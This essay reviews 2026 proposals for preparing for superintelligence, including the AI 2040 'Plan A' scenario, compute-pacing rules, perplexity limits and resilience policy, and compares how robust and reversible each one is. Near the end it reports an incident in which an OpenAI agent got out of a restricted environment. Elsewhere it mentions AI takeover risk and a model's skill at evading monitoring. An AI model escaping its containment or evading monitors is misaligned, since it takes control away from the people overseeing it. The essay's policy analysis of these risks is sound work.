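Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends multiplying the probability that superintelligence arrives at each date by the good that work would do if it arrived then. Suppose there is a 20% chance of superintelligence soon, and that work would do three times as much good if it comes soon as if it comes later. The early date contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to the value of the work, less than the 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from later dates. The early date could count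 for even less, since a three-year project does no good if superintelligence arrives in two.

### When nobody can tell what helps

The calculation assumes that preparation helps whenever people need it, and a deeper objection is that nobody can tell whether it will. A policy adopted today would affect a world with superintelligence through a long series of decisions by companies, governments and AI, and a small mistake in predicting any of them could mean that a policy meant to help does harm.

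MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals show how hard it can be to know whether to speed AI progress up or slow it down. They want to slow the intelligence explosion so that institutions can keep up. They also suggest that starting it sooner might help, because researchers would have used up some of the possible software improvements before AI took over the work, leaving less room for a sudden jump. So two donors with their aim could fund opposite policies. Nick Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. For instance, a pause that only careful companies obeyed could let a reckless one take the lead.

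Even a modest chance of harm changes the answer. In the original example, suppose preparation might backfire when people need it, costing them 5 instead of saving 5. If the chance of this is one in six, the average saving falls to about 3.3, and acting now has no net benefit. If the chance is any higher, acting now does more harm than good on average. People who are deeply uncertain cannot say whether the chance is one in ten or one in two, so they cannot use the calculation to decide.

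But the same uncertainty applies to waiting. A government that passes no law still affects which company wins and who controls its AI, without knowing whether those effects will be good. Deep uncertainty is a reason to wait only if people will learn something useful while they can still act on it.

People are also less uncertain about some actions than others. Merging all the leading AI projects into one could reduce dangerous competition but also put enormous power in a few hands, so nobody can say with much confidence whether it would be good. It is much harder to think of a way that teaching officials how AI works would cause a disaster.

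When the direction is unclear, people can start with actions they can undo. A government can stop using an AI adviser, abandon a draft law or let a temporary rule expire. In the example, people might be able to notice a failed preparation and reverse it, cutting the damage from 5 to 1. Acting now would then be worthwhile if the chance of failure was below about 28%, up from 17%.

Other actions, such as publishing a model's weights, are permanent. Even a warning can be hard to take back. MacAskill and Moorhouse want more leaders to understand what superintelligence could do, but a leader who becomes convinced that superintelligence will decide the balance of power may choose to race to build it.

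International agreements can be hard to undo even when countries have a legal right to withdraw. Countries can leave the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, but it has remained effectively unchanged for almost 60 years. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027, mainly because of what senior international officials had told them. They see this as a rare chance to set good rules before anyone can exploit the resources of the Solar System, but bad rules could last just as long.

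Avoiding every permanent commitment would rule out some of the most valuable early preparations. The agreement between the United States and China would be useless if the winner could cancel it, and a limit on a president's power does little good if the president can remove it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it would be very difficult to make promises to share power credible. Before making such agreements, governments need good reason to believe that the terms would still be acceptable in a world they cannot predict. A promise not to conquer the other country is more likely to remain acceptable than a detailed formula for dividing industries that do not yet exist.

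## What preparation makes sense when the outcome is unclear?

People preparing now have to choose between proposals without knowing whether superintelligence will arrive in two years, in twenty or never. They can compare them by asking whether each would help in many different futures, whether people could undo it if it proved to be a mistake, and whether they could finish it in time.

Few proposals do well on every test. An agreement strong enough to delay superintelligence could take years to negotiate and be hard to leave. A training course for officials is easy to arrange and cancel, but it would not hold back any AI company. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives most weight to keeping options open. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build their ability to regulate competently, in case it becomes clear that they need to.

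### AI 2040: Plan A

The most ambitious proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 subtitled *Plan A*. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments jointly hold back AI research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Governments should buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. Companies should publish all their AI research. Other companies and countries should be able to catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly. The arrangement should also be reversible. Chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed after some years, companies could race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. If the deal broke down,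 the two countries would therefore destroy the data centres built since it was made.

The agreement has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes how the two countries would check on each other. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors at those companies could ensure new chips go only to licensed customers. Investigators would find existing chips from sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres. Both countries would then move the chips to licensed sites, where the other side's inspectors could install monitoring devices. Those devices would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo's team expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add at most about 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

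The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody has tried such a search against a government that was hiding chips, so the 98.5% is a guess. If inspectors found only 95%, the secret project could have more than three times as much computing power.

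The plan has a deadline partly because someone might run a secret project. Arms control agreements also tend to break down, as New START did when Russia suspended it in 2023. As chips and algorithms improve, people may eventually be able to train dangerous AI on a university's computers, and inspectors could not monitor every university.

### Why the slow path is still fast

Under Plan A, countries let AI improve until the mid-2030s, when it reaches the level of top human experts. They then pause its development and use the AI they have to work out how to make superintelligence safe. During the pause, AI stops getting smarter, but the number of AI workers still doubles once or twice a year. These workers are cheaper and faster than people, and they can direct robots that build more robots. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Countries then limit growth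 to one doubling a year by capping computing power and trading permits for it. According to a footnote, world GDP grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, which is between seven and eight doublings.

The limit would also keep either the United States or China from getting far ahead of the other. Without it, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years.

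Employers would have little reason to hire people when AI could do the same work for less, so only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which rises with the production of computing power from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The dividend grows 64-fold while the economy at most quadruples, so the $1.6 million figure is a poor guide to what people could buy.

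Kokotajlo gives the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that an alarmed American president could not simply carry out such a plan, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and the Senate has to consent to treaties. Kokotajlo compares the plan to the Second World War, when hundreds of American and Soviet officials worked together continuously although their governments distrusted each other. The comparison is a fair answer to people who think rivals can't cooperate, but a weaker one to Friedman, because Congress had declared war and given the president sweeping powers.

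The plan would also stop being reversible near the end. Around 2040, once people are very confident that AI shares their values, governments would give it the final say over nuclear weapons so that it can refuse a reckless order. A president could not easily take that power back, since the arrangement would be useless otherwise.

### Slowing down in the United States first

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. "Pacing" means choosing how fast AI develops, whereas a pause stops it. Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice.

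The AI Futures Project's August paper, *How to pace the US frontier*, offers several answers, starting with a temporary pause. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A looser rule would require at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Safety research is hard to tell apart from other AI research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be giving its discoveries to its competitors.

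Another rule would allow companies to use an AI model for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public could then use each new model before the company used it to build the next one. If AI improves slowly, this rule would have little effect, because a nine-month-old model would be almost as good as a new one. The rule therefore makes sense in many possible futures, and people who doubt that takeoff will be fast would have less reason to object.

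The project's preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might cap it at about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total chance of a takeover would be about 42%. If the slowdown stretched this period to 30 months, the chance would rise to about 60%, so a longer takeoff would require a stricter monthly limit. By the project's own account, 1% is enormously high by the standards of aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It is also unclear whether any assessor could tell a 1% risk from a 3% one.

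Larsen and Dean made a simpler proposal in November in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would check the reports, and the government or the companies could then cap the share used for research that makes AI more capable. In their example, a company starts with 64% going to this research and 19% to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent a takeover and would use it to arrange a longer slowdown.

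### Altman and Brockman's limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Their statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI), presents these limits as a way to keep people in charge while companies continue to build smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

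They take their suggested measure, perplexity, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text), so a limit would forbid models whose perplexity was too low. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit, which the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) summarises in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

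Loss doesn't measure what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's index of overall ability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

A company could also change its training to worsen the model's loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test, so its perplexity would be infinite, however capable it was. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

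Kaplan's third worry is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track each finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under the limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave similarly, a fixed limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because a company under the limit would have more reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

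Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as a first step that others could improve. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so progress could quickly catch up with where it would have been once somebody lifted or broke the limit. A cap on computing power has a similar problem, since a company could switch its chips back to research overnight. Being able to undo a limit easily helps if the limit was a mistake, but is otherwise dangerous.

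### Objections to slowing down

**Lost benefits.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down so that safety work can keep up. Suppose a year's delay led to 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented, about half of all deaths in a year. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. But it is hard to know whether a particular slowdown would lower that chance at all.

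Alexander replies that under Plan A a cure for cancer could arrive by 2035, much sooner than most opponents of a slowdown expect even without one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, likewise writes that the progress opponents call fast is not that fast compared with what he expects. This reply should persuade only people who think superintelligence is near. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually would think a slowdown delays useful medicine and adds little safety.

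The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and algorithms. American companies also have weak security, so racing ahead might give China a more powerful model to steal. On this view, the United States could slow down for up to a year and speed up again if China came close.

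Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) replies that this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead allows. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. They disagree mostly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. A domestic slowdown might be enough if the work takes one year, but not if it takes ten.

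Proposals to slow AI raise concerns about concentrated control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the AI industry should set its own speed, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Others fear that governments would have to monitor everyone's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Plan A would restrict consumer chips only if production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level.

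Simple rules can limit the abuse of this power. A cap on research computing is the same for every company, whereas a hostile government could use case-by-case risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. Open research would help too, because outsiders could see which values a company was training into its AI. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* also argues that people could learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. But under Plan A two governments would still control nearly all the world's AI chips, and other countries would receive a share of the benefits without a real vote.

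### Better decisions and early rules

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend several preparations that do not depend on slowing AI down. They want the politicians and company leaders with the most influence over AI to be responsible, accountable and better informed about what an intelligence explosion could involve. For example, a minister who has already thought about the risks and benefits of an automated army would need less time to judge a general's request for one.

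They also want people to use AI more widely for reasoning, such as forecasting the effects of a law, checking claims and finding compromises in a negotiation. This would help with ordinary problems even if superintelligence never arrived, and officials could begin with existing models. Plan A also relies on trustworthy AI forecasters to convince voters to support difficult policies. The main danger is that if most officials used the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could influence all their decisions. A government could reduce this risk by using several advisers from competing companies and comparing their forecasts with what happened.

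They also recommend beginning to design institutions for areas that have few rules, especially digital minds and the resources of space. Waiting is risky because companies that have already sold millions of apparently conscious AIs, or claimed an asteroid, will resist new limits. But nobody yet knows whether computers can be conscious, so a detailed permanent law would probably be wrong. A legislature could instead delay any decision on AI voting rights and require companies to keep records of how they trained such systems. Countries could agree not to claim resources beyond the Solar System for 20 years.

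### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose a policy of resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever form AI takes. They would fund research on risks, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences against cyberattacks and disease.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to restricting who can develop AI, partly because restrictions become harder to enforce as the cost of training a given model falls. Restrictions could also leave society dependent on a few companies, so a flaw in one model would affect everyone who used it. And many dangers depend on how people use a model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so email providers have to catch the fraud. They therefore favour competition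 and open models, which let defenders use the same technology as attackers.

Resilience does well on two of the tests. Secure hospitals and power stations are useful in almost any future, and a government can revise most of the policies as it learns. But resilience depends on surviving the first serious failures. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack and buy better software, but people could not learn from an AI takeover that permanently removed them from power. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely. Someone who gives it even a 5% chance has good reason to want both resilience and a way to slow AI down, although open models would make a slowdown harder to enforce.

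### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Would it help in many futures? | Could people undo it? | Could they do it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Mainly if superintelligence is near and hard to make safe | Mostly, until AI has the final say over nuclear weapons | Monitoring devices need one or two years, and negotiations could take longer |
| Audited reports on computing power | Yes | Yes | Probably within months, if companies cooperate |
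| 15% cap on capabilities research | Mainly if takeoff is near | Yes, but progress could then surge | Larsen and Dean propose January 2027 |
| Nine-month delay before AI does AI research | Yes, with little cost if progress is slow | Yes | Auditors first have to define AI research |
| Perplexity limit | Only if pretraining still matters a lot | Yes, but progress could then surge | Companies already measure it |
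| AI advice for officials | Yes | Yes, unless officials come to depend on it | They can start now |
| Early rules for digital minds and space | Only if people build such minds or industries | Yes, if the rules expire | Treaties are slow |
| Resilience | Yes, except against a sudden takeover | Mostly | Reporting rules are quick, but infrastructure takes years |

Audited reports on computing power do best across the three tests. They would not slow anything by themselves, but nobody could enforce a cap without them. They would also provide evidence that sceptics and supporters both lack. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly begins with public disclosure of how far companies have automated their research. The nine-month delay is the most attractive of the actual limits, because its drawbacks arise mainly in the futures where people would most need it.

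### What governments and companies have done

ARI (2026) reports that by August 2026 the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of leading AI models without specifying its criteria. Three states had passed safety laws for the most advanced AI, although the federal government had opposed state regulation. Congress was considering many bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that international meetings had moved away from safety.

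On 4 October, President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. A task force can coordinate agencies, but a lasting limit on private research would probably need a law. The White House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which by Amodei's account encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, and took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help officials respond to an accident, but it would not let either country inspect the other's data centres.

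Elsewhere, preparation has mostly meant planning. The British government published GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to help policymakers think about different futures, but not as a statement of policy. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes a July workshop in Washington where 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations looked for actions worth taking in 2026 under two very different scenarios.

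Companies have taken some voluntary steps. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September when an agent got out of a restricted environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI spends an extra 20% of computing power on safety monitoring. Yet the company also aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and pace AI development more generally. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

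### What is still missing

No outside body can yet make these companies keep their promises. If OpenAI adopted a perplexity limit and a competitor released a better model the next month, OpenAI would lose customers by keeping its word. Its managers would also decide whether its safeguards were good enough to pass the limit. A workable rule needs a named auditor, a penalty large enough to deter violations and a way to settle disputes while models are still changing. The August proposals cover the auditors in some detail but leave much of the rest for later.

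Another gap in preparation is the devices an international agreement would need. Governments could fund them now and test them on a few data centres without deciding whether to use them. If the devices failed, negotiators would learn early that they needed a different kind of agreement. If development takes one or two years and nobody starts until a crisis, the takeoff could be over before the devices are ready.

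The proposals for slowing AI down in the United States would also do little for people who lose their jobs. Under a 70% rule, companies would have more computing power for customers, so existing models could spread through offices faster even while new models arrived more slowly. Plan A includes an income for everyone, but the dividend depends on the economy having already grown enormously. If AI replaced many workers before producing that wealth, a country would have to pay for support from ordinary taxes while fewer people were earning taxable wages.
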